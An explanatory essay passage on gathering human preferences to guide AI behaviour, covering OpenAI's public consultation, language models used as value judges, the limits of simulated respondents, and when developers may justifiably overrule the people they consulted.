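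OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, both automatically and by having a researcher read the responses. The automated process missed that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher noticed it. Staff then adopted some proposals, deferred some and set others aside. Participants never voted on the final wording, so they were consulted but had no power to decide. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in such work.

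### Can a language model answer for people?

Developers have good reason to try using language models as judges, because a model can judge thousands of answers for less than one annotator's daily pay. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which of two answers better expressed a given value. On 120 comparisons that people had also labelled, it matched the human labels 86% of the time for secular against traditional values, and 78% for self-expression against survival values (a concern for economic and physical security). However, recognising a value in a text is easier than knowing what a particular person wants.

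Individual preferences are harder to predict than the crowd's combined ranking. When Hitzig and colleagues scored new answers against CoVal's criteria, the scores matched an individual participant's preference a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. A gap like this is natural when people disagree. If 70% of people prefer the same answer in every pair, a perfect predictor of the majority's choice is still wrong about the other 30%. A simulated respondent tested only against the crowd's ranking could therefore look accurate while misrepresenting all the people who disagree with the majority.

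Simulated people can also make a sample look more diverse than it is. The 1,497 artificial respondents in Brodkey and colleagues' blue-sky test came from only sixteen personas, and generating more respondents from those personas would not have added new kinds of people.

Language models are more useful for suggesting what people might want than for answering in their place. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested could express traditional values when asked for variety, but rarely did so otherwise. A collector could ask a model for varied answers, including ones that annotators would otherwise never see, and then ask real people which they prefer. Putting the simulated answers straight into the training data would replace people's views with the model's guesses.

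### When people's preferences are a poor guide

An AI that follows accurate preference data can still behave badly. Kirk and colleagues note that some people want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. Others may want things that harm someone else. One question in CoVal came from a fictional manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. Participants mostly opposed helping him, but a different panel might have approved, and a faithful method would have recorded that approval.

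The developer may know about risks that participants couldn't see. OpenAI's participants judged one conversation at a time, so they had little reason to consider what would happen if a permissive rule on political persuasion applied to millions of users. The company weighed such risks in its internal review, which seems reasonable.

A developer that overrules the people it asked owes them a good explanation, the same standard Pitkin set for political representatives. It should also leave their answers unchanged and record its own decision separately. If it edits or deletes the answers, anyone who later uses the dataset will see agreement that never existed.
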